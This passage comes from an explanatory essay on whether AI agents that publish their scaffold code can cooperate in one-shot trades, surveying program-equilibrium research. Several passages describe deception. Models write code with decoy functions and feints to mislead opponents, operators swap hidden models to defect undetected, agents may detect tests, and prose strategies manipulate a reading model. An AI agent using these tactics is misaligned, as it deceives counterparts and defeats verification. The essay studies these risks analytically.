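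To support cooperation, a rule in the code must prevent defection. The limit of 500 also breaks the condition, since no model can make `settle` pay 620, but it prevents the buyer from cooperating and still allows it to defect. The proof uses the assumption only for the programs actually in play, so it implies that a player cannot be cooperating in a pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma if some available model, placed in the scaffold that player has shown, would have defected in the same situation. Cooperation therefore needs binding code on both sides. A buyer whose code guarantees payment cannot establish cooperation with a seller whose code leaves the contents of the box to a model.

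Like binding code, proof of which model is running could keep the theorem from applying, because the theorem assumes the operator can choose freely among models. A penalty for defecting would change the payoffs. The theorem also assumes that owners take every profitable opportunity, and many operators may be more decent than that. A seller who believes so can still ship the goods, since an honest seller needs only a better than one-third chance of payment, but the seller has to base that belief on something other than the code.

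### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem gives a condition under which transparency makes no difference. Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on how much transparency is needed for cooperation, using eight programs and the payoffs from the buyer and seller's game. Two programs always cooperate or always defect. Four simulate the opponent against simple programs and respond to what it does there. The other two search for proofs about the opponent, and one of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.

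Each program had a *caution* level between 0 and 1. At caution 0.8, a program cooperates if it believes there is at least a 0.8 probability that its opponent is one it would knowingly cooperate with. The beliefs were deliberately imprecise, so a reader easily confuses programs that act alike against most of the eight programs when it has behavioural signals, or programs whose source code has a similar structure when it has syntactic ones.

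To compare the two kinds of signal, Duclaux and colleagues measured the *transparency level*, the fraction of a reader's uncertainty about which program it faces that is removed by what it observes. If *B* is the opponent's program and *S* the signal, the level is

*t* = 1 − *H*(*B* | *S*) / *H*(*B*),

where *H*(*B*) is the uncertainty before the signal, in bits, and *H*(*B* | *S*) is the average uncertainty left after it. Eight equally likely programs make three bits. A signal that leaves one bit on average has a level of two thirds.

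They varied *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they computed all the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Full cooperation appeared abruptly. With behavioural signals and caution 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at *t* = 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. The lowest levels that allowed full cooperation were:

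| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signals | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Syntactic signals | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled without settling and cooperated about a fifth of the time. At caution 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain, so cooperation requires full transparency. At full transparency, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

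The sharp thresholds depend on the answer assumed for an open question in logic about how long certain proofs must be. This answer affects the outcomes of two pairings, both involving DupocBot. If the assumption is wrong, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria then also exist in some ranges of low transparency, with ranges above them that have none.

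The experiments also differ from the theorem in why cooperation fails. Each blurred belief gives the most weight to the program actually submitted, so a reader who knew how the beliefs were produced could identify its opponent at any level above zero. No deviation was therefore strictly undetectable. The eight programs instead take each belief at face value, and below the threshold they are too cautious to cooperate on so vague a belief. A published scaffold could fail in the same way if it contained a good commitment but a wary reader wasn't sure enough of it to act on it.

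None of the eight programs contains a hidden model, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before the theory can be applied to large neural networks. So a figure such as 0.48 can't serve as a target for how much of an agent to disclose. Even within the experiments, the level of disclosure alone didn't determine cooperation. At *t* = 0.5 and caution 0.8, behavioural signals supported full cooperation, while syntactic signals supported none.

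### Learning a lot about the wrong thing

This gap can be far wider when a scaffold's model is hidden. Suppose the buyer uses one of four scaffolds and one of two models, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The seller then starts with three bits of uncertainty. It learns which scaffold the buyer uses by reading the code, which removes two of those bits and gives a transparency level of two thirds. In the experiments with behavioural signals, that level was enough for full cooperation at every caution level up to 0.9.

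Now suppose that one model always pays, the other always withholds, and all four scaffolds leave the decision to the model. The seller puts the chance of payment at 50% both before and after reading the code. The one bit still hidden is which model the buyer runs, and that alone determines whether the buyer pays. Every scaffold can run either model, so the buyer has undetectable deviations and the theorem applies, even at a level of two thirds.

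Having more possible scaffolds raises the level without helping the seller predict payment. With 512 scaffolds and the same two models, the seller starts with ten bits of uncertainty and reading the code removes nine, so the level is 0.9, but the chance of payment is still 50%.

Conversely, suppose two of the four scaffolds always pay after delivery without consulting the model, and the other two never pay. A seller who learns only which group the scaffold belongs to has removed one bit of uncertainty out of three, for a level of one third, but knows whether the buyer will pay. For a counterpart, the useful measure is the share of its uncertainty about the *action* that the code removes, which is 0 in the first example and 1 in this one.

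The first example assumes that the choice of scaffold carries no information about the model. In practice it might, if careful operators tend to choose both well-written scaffolds and well-behaved models. The seller could then treat a well-written scaffold as evidence of a well-behaved model. But a dishonest operator can copy a careful operator's scaffold with almost no effort, and has more reason to do so as more sellers rely on this evidence.

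### Agents neither transparent nor opaque

Philosophers considered partly readable agents long before language models existed. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people can have reason to become conditional cooperators, who cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return and defect against everyone else. A defector can exploit conditional cooperators only if they mistake it for one of them, so the benefit of being one depends largely on how well people can read one another. Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can see their dispositions, but imperfectly.

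The condition for this to pay is easy to derive for the buyer and seller's payoffs. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, with defectors making up the rest. When two conditional cooperators meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a conditional cooperator meets a defector, the defector passes as a cooperator and exploits it with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect. Mutual defection earns 0, so the average payoffs are:

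- for a conditional cooperator, 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- for a defector, 3*rq*

Conditional cooperation pays better if 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 3*rq*. Dividing by 2*rq* and rearranging gives

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

If half the population cooperates conditionally, *p* must be more than twice *q*. If only a tenth does, *p* must be more than six times *q*, because conditional cooperators then seldom meet each other and often meet defectors. Even if almost everyone cooperates conditionally, *p* must be more than 1.5 times *q*.

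Readable code should raise *p* and lower *q*, but it can't if the behaviour depends on a hidden model. Suppose conditional cooperators accept any counterpart that shows the right scaffold, and defectors show it too. A cooperator then accepts a defector as often as it accepts another cooperator. Exploitation requires only the cooperator to accept, whereas mutual cooperation requires both agents to accept, so the ratio of *p* to *q* is at most 1 and the condition fails for any value of *r*. The theorem about undetectable deviations gives the same result without assuming a population.

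Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation, which can happen when only one of two conditional cooperators recognises the other. With the payoffs used here, if each recognises the other independently with probability *c*, they earn 2*c* each on average, because a mismatch gives one of them 3 and the other −1. The condition therefore keeps its form, with *c* in place of *p*.

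Franssen's main objection is that the argument treats *r* as given, so it arguably applies only to one rational actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition strategically, *r* depends on those choices. Deployed agents look more like Franssen's rule-followers than people do, since a scaffold keeps running the same code until someone edits it. But their operators choose the scaffolds strategically, so the objection still applies to the operators.

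The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises another difficulty with applying the idea to people. Even if another player can see that someone intends to cooperate, it is unclear why they should expect that person to follow through when ignoring the intention would bring a better outcome. The entry describes conditional strategies as more convincing when they are treated as designs for agents. The philosopher Peter Danielson treated them this way, writing programs that could read and run one another. Such a strategy is a fixed procedure, whereas an intention can change at the moment of action. A binding rule in an AI agent is also a fixed procedure, but a prompt that tells the model to deal fairly is closer to a visible intention.

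### The least visible way to defect

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) considers players who may believe that switching strategies would cause the other player to switch as well. In its example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued brings a large penalty, but each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose each firm believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. Each firm expects to do better by not suing if ε times the penalty exceeds the reward.

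The buyer and seller's game has the same structure, with a gain of 1 from defecting and a loss of 3 when the other side defects. If defection is detected with probability ε, a player who expects the other side to cooperate gets 2 by cooperating and 3(1 − ε) on average by defecting, so cooperating is better when ε is above one third. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses a similar probability of detection to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas.

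Unlike Tennenholtz, Halpern and Pass don't assume that the players know each other's programs. It is enough that a player believes it might be found out. But their results show only that cooperation *can* be rational. They prove that if players are rational, and believe that everyone would stay rational even if they themselves switched strategies, a strategy is ruled out only if its best possible payoff is below another strategy's worst, either at the start or after other strategies have been ruled out in the same way. In the buyer and seller's game, the best result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 0, so cooperation isn't ruled out, but neither is defection.

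When an agent's scaffold is published, ε, the probability that the seller detects a change, depends on what the operator changes. If the buyer's operator rewrites a binding payment rule and the seller checks the code before shipping, the seller will probably notice. But if the operator replaces the model, the published code may show nothing, and ε is close to zero. An operator who wants to defect will use the least visible method, so a scaffold with a hundred readable rules and one hidden model call on the payment path protects the seller no better than the model call alone.

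Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, considers perfectly predictable players, where each correctly predicts the other's choice and would have done so whatever that choice had been. The resulting equilibrium doesn't always exist, but when it does, it is unique and no other outcome is better for both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is mutual cooperation. No real agent is that predictable, and an agent with a hidden model on its payment path is much less so.

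### Cooperating because the other agent is similar

A counterpart might have reason to cooperate even without seeing the code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld and colleagues, studies games in which each program sees only a single number measuring how similar its opponent is to itself, and uses it to choose an action. Two agents that usually make the same choice may both prefer to cooperate, since each can expect the other to match its choice.

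*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for this kind of reasoning. Let *b* be the probability that if one agent changed its strategy, the other would make the same change. With the buyer and seller's payoffs, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gets 0 if the other follows and 3 if it doesn't, for an average of 3(1 − *b*). Cooperation is stable if this is no more than the 2 each agent gets from mutual cooperation, so *b* must be at least one third. The threshold is the same as for detection, although here the other agent doesn't see or react to anything. Above one third, mutual defection is no longer stable, because an agent that switches to cooperation gets 3*b* − 1 on average, which is more than 0.

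Critics of this reasoning conclude that one should still defect, because a choice can be evidence of what a similar agent will do without influencing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both views still have committed defenders.

Language models differ in how they respond to another agent's similarity. Kundu and colleagues told nine models that they were playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with a given similarity score, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each setting. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other agent's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every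 score.

People can compute a similarity score from observed behaviour without inspecting the internals of either agent, so it seems to suit agents with hidden models. However, the models in the study were poor at judging how informative a score was. Their responses depended little on which tests the score came from, or whether it came from any tests at all. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded even to scores that were random noise. A dishonest seller could therefore try to get a buyer's agent to pay by quoting a high score.

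Kundu and colleagues point out that exact copies would need the same underlying model, scaffold and prompts. Published code can establish that two agents share a scaffold and prompts, but not a model. A genuine score from comparing the agents' past answers gets around this only if the same models are still running when the deal takes place. An operator could earn a high score with one model and then use another to decide about the payment, without changing the score or the published code.

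## How agents read one another's code, and how well

A seller's agent that has received the buyer's code still needs a way to base a decision on it. It can compare the code with its own, prove what the code will do, run it, or ask a language model to judge it. Researchers have developed the first three methods mostly on short programs that contain no model, so it is easiest to see in those programs how each method works and where it fails.

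### Comparing programs

Comparing code takes the least effort, since the reader doesn't have to understand it, but the exact-copy test is brittle. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers adding a list of other programs that the reader also accepts. Someone has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list, and the reader still defects against everything else. If two trade associations each published a standard scaffold, members of one would refuse to deal with members of the other until somebody merged the lists.

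Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried a looser comparison. They asked two instances of DeepSeek-V3 to independently write programs that cooperate with programs similar to themselves. The researchers suggested rough tests, such as counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's text. Over ten runs of a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

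Authors can therefore overcome the exact-copy problem without agreeing on a text. However, the instructions also recommended strategies such as tit for tat (copying the opponent's last move) as a fallback, and some of the cooperation probably came from those. Neither author was trying to cheat, but one who was could write a program that always defects and includes the word "COOPERATE" many times in lines that never run.

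### Proving what a program will do

A program can avoid this trap by ignoring the other's wording and reasoning about its behaviour. Barasz and colleagues call the simplest such program FairBot, and Critch and colleagues call a version of it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```python
def fair_bot(other_code):
    if proof_search(LIMIT, other_code, "other(fair_bot) == 'cooperate'"):
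        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The function `proof_search` checks every possible text of up to `LIMIT` characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate. This program cooperates only if the search finds such a proof, so nobody can exploit it if the rules of proof are sound.

When two of these programs meet, both cooperate, provided the search limit is large enough. This is hard to predict because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted that both searches would reach the limit and both programs would defect. The argument that they cooperate has four steps. Let *A* be the statement that the first program cooperates and *B* the statement that the second one does.

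1. If *A* has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so *B* is true. In the same way, if *B* has a proof, *A* is true.
2. Therefore, if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, "*A* and *B*" is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a formal system able to prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*.
4. The system can prove step 2 from the text of the two programs, so it can prove "*A* and *B*". Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

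Critch showed that the argument still holds when the proof search has a finite limit. But if the limit is very small, neither program can complete any proof, and both defect.

The result depends on what the program does when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it proves that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous, because mutual defection is now the statement that makes itself true. Someone who skimmed the two programs would probably expect the opposite result from each.

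Proving how another program will behave is much less brittle than comparing its code with one's own. Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider wasteful. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. A seller running PrudentBot would therefore send scrap to a buyer whose code pays everyone.

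Searching for a proof is a practical problem because it takes time exponential in the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the search order, so both programs finish in a fraction of a second if they try the right proof first. An operator could therefore attach a proof to its code, and the counterpart would only have to check it, which is much easier than finding one. In 2022 they conjectured that a cleverer search would let two such programs finish on an ordinary computer, but left the question open.

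A proof-based reader also counts only the cooperation it can prove, so it treats a cooperative program that is too convoluted to verify the same as an uncooperative one. This gives operators a reason to write code that is easy to prove things about, but it disadvantages code that depends on a language model, whose behavior is hard to prove anything about.

### Running the other program

Simulation needs no proofs. The seller's program runs the buyer's program, sees what it does and responds in kind. If the buyer's program does the same, however, each run starts another run inside it and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a short version of a program from 2019 that escapes this regress:

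```python
def grounded_fair_bot(other):
    if random() < EPSILON:
        return "cooperate"
    return other(grounded_fair_bot)
```

With a small probability ε, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates outright, which takes 1/ε runs on average (20 if ε is 0.05). Every program further up the chain then copies that choice, so both sides always cooperate.

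In the buyer and seller's game, the other side's cooperation is worth 3 to a player and its own costs 1. Suppose the seller uses this program, and the buyer's program pays with probability *q*. The seller then ships the goods with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, so the buyer's average payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

The buyer's payoff rises with *q* as long as ε is below two thirds, so the buyer does best by always paying. The method's drawback is that, with probability ε, the seller ships to a buyer that never pays.

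Oesterheld also proved that agents can cooperate without reading each other's code in the same way. FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulator and a fourth program, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the other agent's, all cooperate with one another, though PrudentBot and the simulator need suitable settings. The only exception is the copy test, since it and the other four programs defect against each other.

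With three or more parties, the number of simulations can again grow without limit. With three, each program has two others to run, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one when ε is small. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes in advance how deep the simulations go, and each simulated program receives a shortened copy of it. The copy does not show how many levels lie above the program, so the program cannot detect whether it is in a simulation or in the real game.

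### Asking a language model

A programmer faced with unfamiliar code reads it and forms a view. None of these methods works that way, and for a long time nobody could automate it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament on the forum LessWrong in which entrants' programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the opponent's code and played randomly. The hand-written analysers evidently didn't help enough to beat random play, though this doesn't prove that reading code is useless. A successor in 2014 gave entrants a built-in, sandboxed way to simulate an opponent, so they no longer had to write their own analysis.

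Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested them on 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library. The programs were 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 of them made random choices. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then ran the program to check the prediction.

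A descriptive name or comment can give an answer away, so they also made two harder versions of the test. In the masked version they removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In the obfuscated version they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Some of the results, as the percentage of programs classified correctly:

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
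|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The models that read the code well were clearly following its logic, since they lost only a few points without the names. Working through the steps before answering raised scores substantially, and nearly doubled Mistral Small's. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. But the library is public, and the models may have seen some of these strategies in training.

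Accuracy was significantly lower on the programs that make random choices. Some of that gap may come from chance rather than misreading. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round has about a 60% chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so even a perfect reader would often get the answer wrong.

An accuracy of 88% would be good enough for many deals. If a conditional cooperator recognises another with probability 0.88 and mistakes a defector for one with probability 0.12, the ratio of the two probabilities is about 7.3. By the condition derived earlier from Gauthier's argument, conditional cooperation then does better than defection if conditional cooperators make up more than about 8% of the population. That calculation assumes that defectors' code is no harder to read than anyone else's. A dishonest operator would write code to fool readers, and none of the 239 programs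 was written that way.

### Programs written to be read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment included program authors with a motive to deceive. The model Kimi K2 wrote programs under one of three instructions. The cooperative instruction was to maximise its score without deceiving or harming the opponent. The deceptive instruction allowed it to mislead the opponent, including through how its code looked. The payoff-maximising instruction was only to maximise its score. Each match lasted ten rounds, and in each round both sides wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing.

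The agents played two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

Cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising authors all scored best against cooperative authors. The deceptive and payoff-maximising authors exploited cooperative ones moderately, but deceptive authors gained little, scoring not much higher than their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the purpose of each new program. Cooperative authors mostly wrote countermeasures to the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive authors tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints (programs meant mainly to mislead) more than rarely. Payoff-maximising authors mixed exploitation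 and defence depending on the situation.

In one match of the Coin Game, a deceptive author planned to look one move ahead, predicting the opponent's reply to each of its own moves. It meant to hide this with a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move`, a misleading comment about a "slightly improved greedy heuristic", and bland names for the functions that carried it out. The finished program had only the bland names, and anyone who followed the main loop could see the look-ahead. A more skilled author would presumably have kept the decoy.

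The masked test suggests that a reader can defend itself by stripping out comments and replacing every name before judging the code. This lowers its accuracy by a few points but removes most of the places where an author could plant misleading text. An agent's scaffold is harder to clean this way because its prompts are English text that affects what the agent does. The reader needs the prompts to know what the agent will do, so it has to read whatever the operator wrote there, possibly including sentences aimed at the reader.

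The programs did most of their code reading in the first round. After that they seldom inspected the opponent's text during play and relied on the history of moves instead. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous one, so the agents writing them were still reading the opponent's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Readable code matters most in a single sale between strangers because, as in the first round, there is no history to rely on.

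Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which the types of author that earn more become more common, to see which would last. Payoff-maximising authors took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative authors was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the language model that writes an agent's program does all the reading. It receives the other agent's code, writes a program in response, and improves it using error messages and the score. The two agents take turns. In three small coordination games, the programs reached the best joint result almost at once. In a harder task, where two agents had to meet at food items on a grid and pick them up together, the scores stayed unstable and fell in the later steps.

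Both agents received the same payoff in the coordination games and shared the rewards in the foraging task, so neither had anything to gain by misleading the other. In the buyer and seller's game, taking turns leads to cooperation only if the buyer's program already makes payment conditional when the seller reads it. If that program pays everyone, the seller's best response is a program that ships scrap.

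### When the program contains a model call

All of this concerns programs whose text fully determines their behaviour. But one line of the buyer's function `settle` calls a hidden model to decide whether to pay, and each way of reading the code handles that line differently.

Comparing code doesn't show which model actually answers the call, which is how the seller discussed earlier could swap its model and exploit the buyer. If the code names the model, the comparison includes that name, but the name doesn't prove which model is running.

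A seller running FairBot can prove that `settle` never pays more than 500, but it can't prove that `settle` pays, because that depends on the buyer's model. It therefore defects, even if the model would pay every time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Proofs can still work when a program acts randomly. Critch and colleagues describe a version of their program that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that the other cooperates with at least that probability, and two of these both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time. But the proof relies on probabilities written in the code, and the code doesn't contain the model's probabilities.

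The same obstacle arises if the *reader* contains a model. Suppose the buyer's agent asks a language model to judge the seller's code and pays if the verdict is good. A seller that relies on proof can't prove what the verdict will be, so it defects. An agent that reads by judgement therefore can't cooperate with one that reads by proof, even if both are willing to.

A language model reading `settle` can still point out that payment depends on one model call and guess how a typical model would respond to the instruction about fair dealing. The 88% accuracy does not apply to this guess, because the text in that test contained everything that determined the answer.

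Simulation is the only one of the four that can go through the model call, because the reader only has to run the model, not understand it. The seller needs access to the model to do this.

### Running a replica

The seller can often buy that access, because many operators rent their model from a developer who sells it to anyone. If the buyer publishes its scaffold and names the exact model version it uses, the seller can rent the same version and run it in the same code, producing a replica of the buyer's agent without holding the weights. The seller replaces `courier_confirms` with a stand-in that returns yes and `pay` with one that only records the call. It then enters the real order and messages and checks whether the replica calls `pay`. For `settle`, each trial takes one model call.

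A seller could combine this with Oesterheld's program by shipping without checking with probability ε, and otherwise running the replica once and shipping if the replica pays. By the earlier calculation, the buyer's payoff then rises with the probability *q* that its model pays. This gives the buyer's operator a reason to choose a model that pays, which the published code alone could not provide. It holds only if the same model runs in the replica and handles the deal, because an operator who can switch models afterwards can still deviate undetected.

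Models usually choose their output partly at random, so the replica and the real agent can give different answers to identical input. If the model pays 90% of the time, one trial matches the real outcome only 82% of the time. More trials help the seller estimate *q*, the chance of payment. An honest seller needs that chance to be above one third. If it were at or below that level, three payments in three trials would happen less than 4% of the time. For Oesterheld's program a single trial is enough, since the seller ships more often as *q* rises, even if it can't predict a particular payment.

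Private memory is a more serious problem. The open loop `run` begins by loading the buyer's notes on the seller, so a replica without those notes is a different agent. The buyer could publish them, but the seller couldn't tell whether they were complete. One omitted line, such as "this seller cheated us in March", might be enough to stop the real buyer from paying when the replica would.

The model may also suspect that the deal is a test. Models sometimes remark during safety evaluations that they may be in one, though a model can consider this possibility without behaving differently. If the replica's input is identical to the real input, the model can't tell them apart and should be equally suspicious of both. Small differences, such as an empty notes file or a tracking number that looks invented, could give the replica away. The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*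 can't detect a simulation because their designers built them that way, but sellers who run replicas have to prevent detection by imitating the real input carefully.

### Reading the parameters

A replica shows the seller what the model does. If agents could also see each other's parameters, another name for weights, they could make their own behaviour depend on them directly. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, work out what this would add in a very simple case. Each player *i* chooses one number, θᵢ, and cooperates with probability

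*p*ᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. If γ is zero, neither responds at all. Both players start near zero and repeatedly adjust their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

With the buyer and seller's payoffs, a small increase in θᵢ raises the player's own cooperation, at a cost of 1 per unit, and the other player's cooperation by γ times as much, which is worth 3 per unit. The increase pays if 3γ > 1, so both players drift towards cooperation when γ is above one third and towards defection when it is below. Todorov and colleagues prove a general version. If *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for exploiting the other side and *S* for being exploited, the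 threshold is

γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

In another experiment, a small neural network replaced the fixed formula. The relevant quantity was then how sensitive a player is to the other's parameter relative to its own. When this ratio started at 1.5, above the threshold, learning led to high payoffs for both players. When both sensitivities started at zero, the players didn't reliably learn to cooperate, although the network could represent the cooperative arrangement. So even full access to parameters may not be enough for cooperation unless someone sets up the agents to respond to each other from the start.

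Todorov and colleagues describe their models as intentionally idealised, with symmetric players who meet once and see everything. The formula also gives each number a known meaning, which the weights of a language model don't have. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why one neural network cannot usefully take another's weights as input. The first is that there are too many weights. A network able to read them would have to be larger than the network it reads, and a third network reading the second would have to be larger again. The second reason is that weights don't describe behaviour uniquely, because rearranging a network's hidden units changes the list of numbers but not the behaviour.

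Language models have made some progress in working directly with the weights of very small networks. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model read a network's parameters as plain numbers, diagnosed what the network had been trained on, and repaired a faulty network by editing a small fraction of its parameters. In the paper's own experiments, a language model has to write every weight of a game-playing network from the game's rules alone. Such a network can be audited because each weight comes with a stated reason, which nobody can supply for weights produced by training.

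Having the weights would help the seller only modestly in practice. The seller could run the replica on its own machines and, where the answer is a single word, compute the exact probability of "release" for a given order instead of estimating it from repeated trials. It would still lack the buyer's private notes.

### Strategies written in prose

If a language model does the reading, agents' strategies may not need to be written in code. In Glass's game, each player's strategy is a short text in English. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or takes everything. A language model reads both players' texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires against this particular recipient. The payoff is the logarithm of one plus the amount received, so sharing raises the recipient's payoff by about five times as much as it lowers the dictator's.

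Glass entered nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself. "Mirror", which shares if the recipient would share with it, came first. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging the same texts, agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 78. All the disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy that shares too freely counts as subsidising exploiters. In eight of Claude Fable 5's rounds, a safety filter mistook a harmless strategy for a cybersecurity risk, and another model had to take over. An agent that triggers such a filter might never have its code read.

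Two Mirrors raise the same puzzle as two FairBots, because both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. FairBots cooperate because of a theorem, and Oesterheld's programs do so because they have a small chance of cooperating outright. The Mirrors shared because the judge chose that reading. In a similar case, its reasoning was that reciprocal strategies like tit for tat are cooperative in nature. Glass argues that whoever wrote such a strategy must have meant it this way, but the text allows either reading, and a more suspicious judge could have had both Mirrors take.

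Glass argues that programs have become superfluous in games of this kind. The sensible entry today would be a program that sends the opponent's source code to an AI, gets back a description of the opponent's strategy and acts on it. At that point, Glass writes, "the program layer is vestigial", because the decision depends entirely on the description. People and organisations also usually have to rely on descriptions of one another, since they learn about one another by investigating and almost never by reading source code.

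This is a convincing account of how agents read code. Hand-written analysis failed in 2013, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs largely stopped inspecting code after the first round, while the models writing them kept adapting to it. The account is much less convincing about what the counterpart should be given to read. In Glass's tournament, the organiser's judge works out every decision from the published text, so a player cannot publish one strategy and follow another. Glass makes this point when explaining why the strategies work as commitments. The judge has the same role as the computer in Tennenholtz's game, which runs the programs exactly as submitted.

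A buyer and a seller usually have no such judge. If the buyer's operator publishes the sentence "I pay sellers who deal fairly", that sentence is at most a prompt, whereas a line of code that pays once the courier has confirmed delivery is a binding rule. Both are easy to read, but a language model could summarise them in the same words and leave out what matters most to the seller, which is whether the buyer is bound to pay.

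Prose also exposes the reader to manipulation. A commenter on *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, the forum post that announced the game, predicted that the best entries would be texts that make any model reading them favour their author, and suggested going back to programs. The reply was that the organiser reviews entries by hand and rejects clear attempts at manipulation, and that programs had proved unworkable because it is too difficult for one program to analyse another. Nine strategies can be reviewed by hand, but agents that deal with thousands of strangers would have to do without such review, and a seller could then use its text to attack the buyer's model.

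Terms written in prose can be binding if the parties give a judge power over the money. The buyer could deposit the 400 for the printer with a third party, which would pay the seller if a model that both sides had agreed on found that the seller had met the published terms. But the third party's rule for sending the money where the judge decides is also code. The seller would want to read that rule for itself, and it is short enough to check without a language model's help.

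## How the model can undermine the code, and designs that limit it

A seller can read the buyer's code correctly and still be wrong about the agent, because a rule that looks binding may depend on the hidden model in a place the seller didn't check. The model can behave in ways the seller doesn't expect wherever the code leaves open a choice, the source of a fact, the combination of permitted steps, or the contents of the scaffold itself.

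### What the code leaves open

The easiest gap to spot is a model call that decides the outcome, such as the one in `settle`, where the model can choose badly without breaking any rule.

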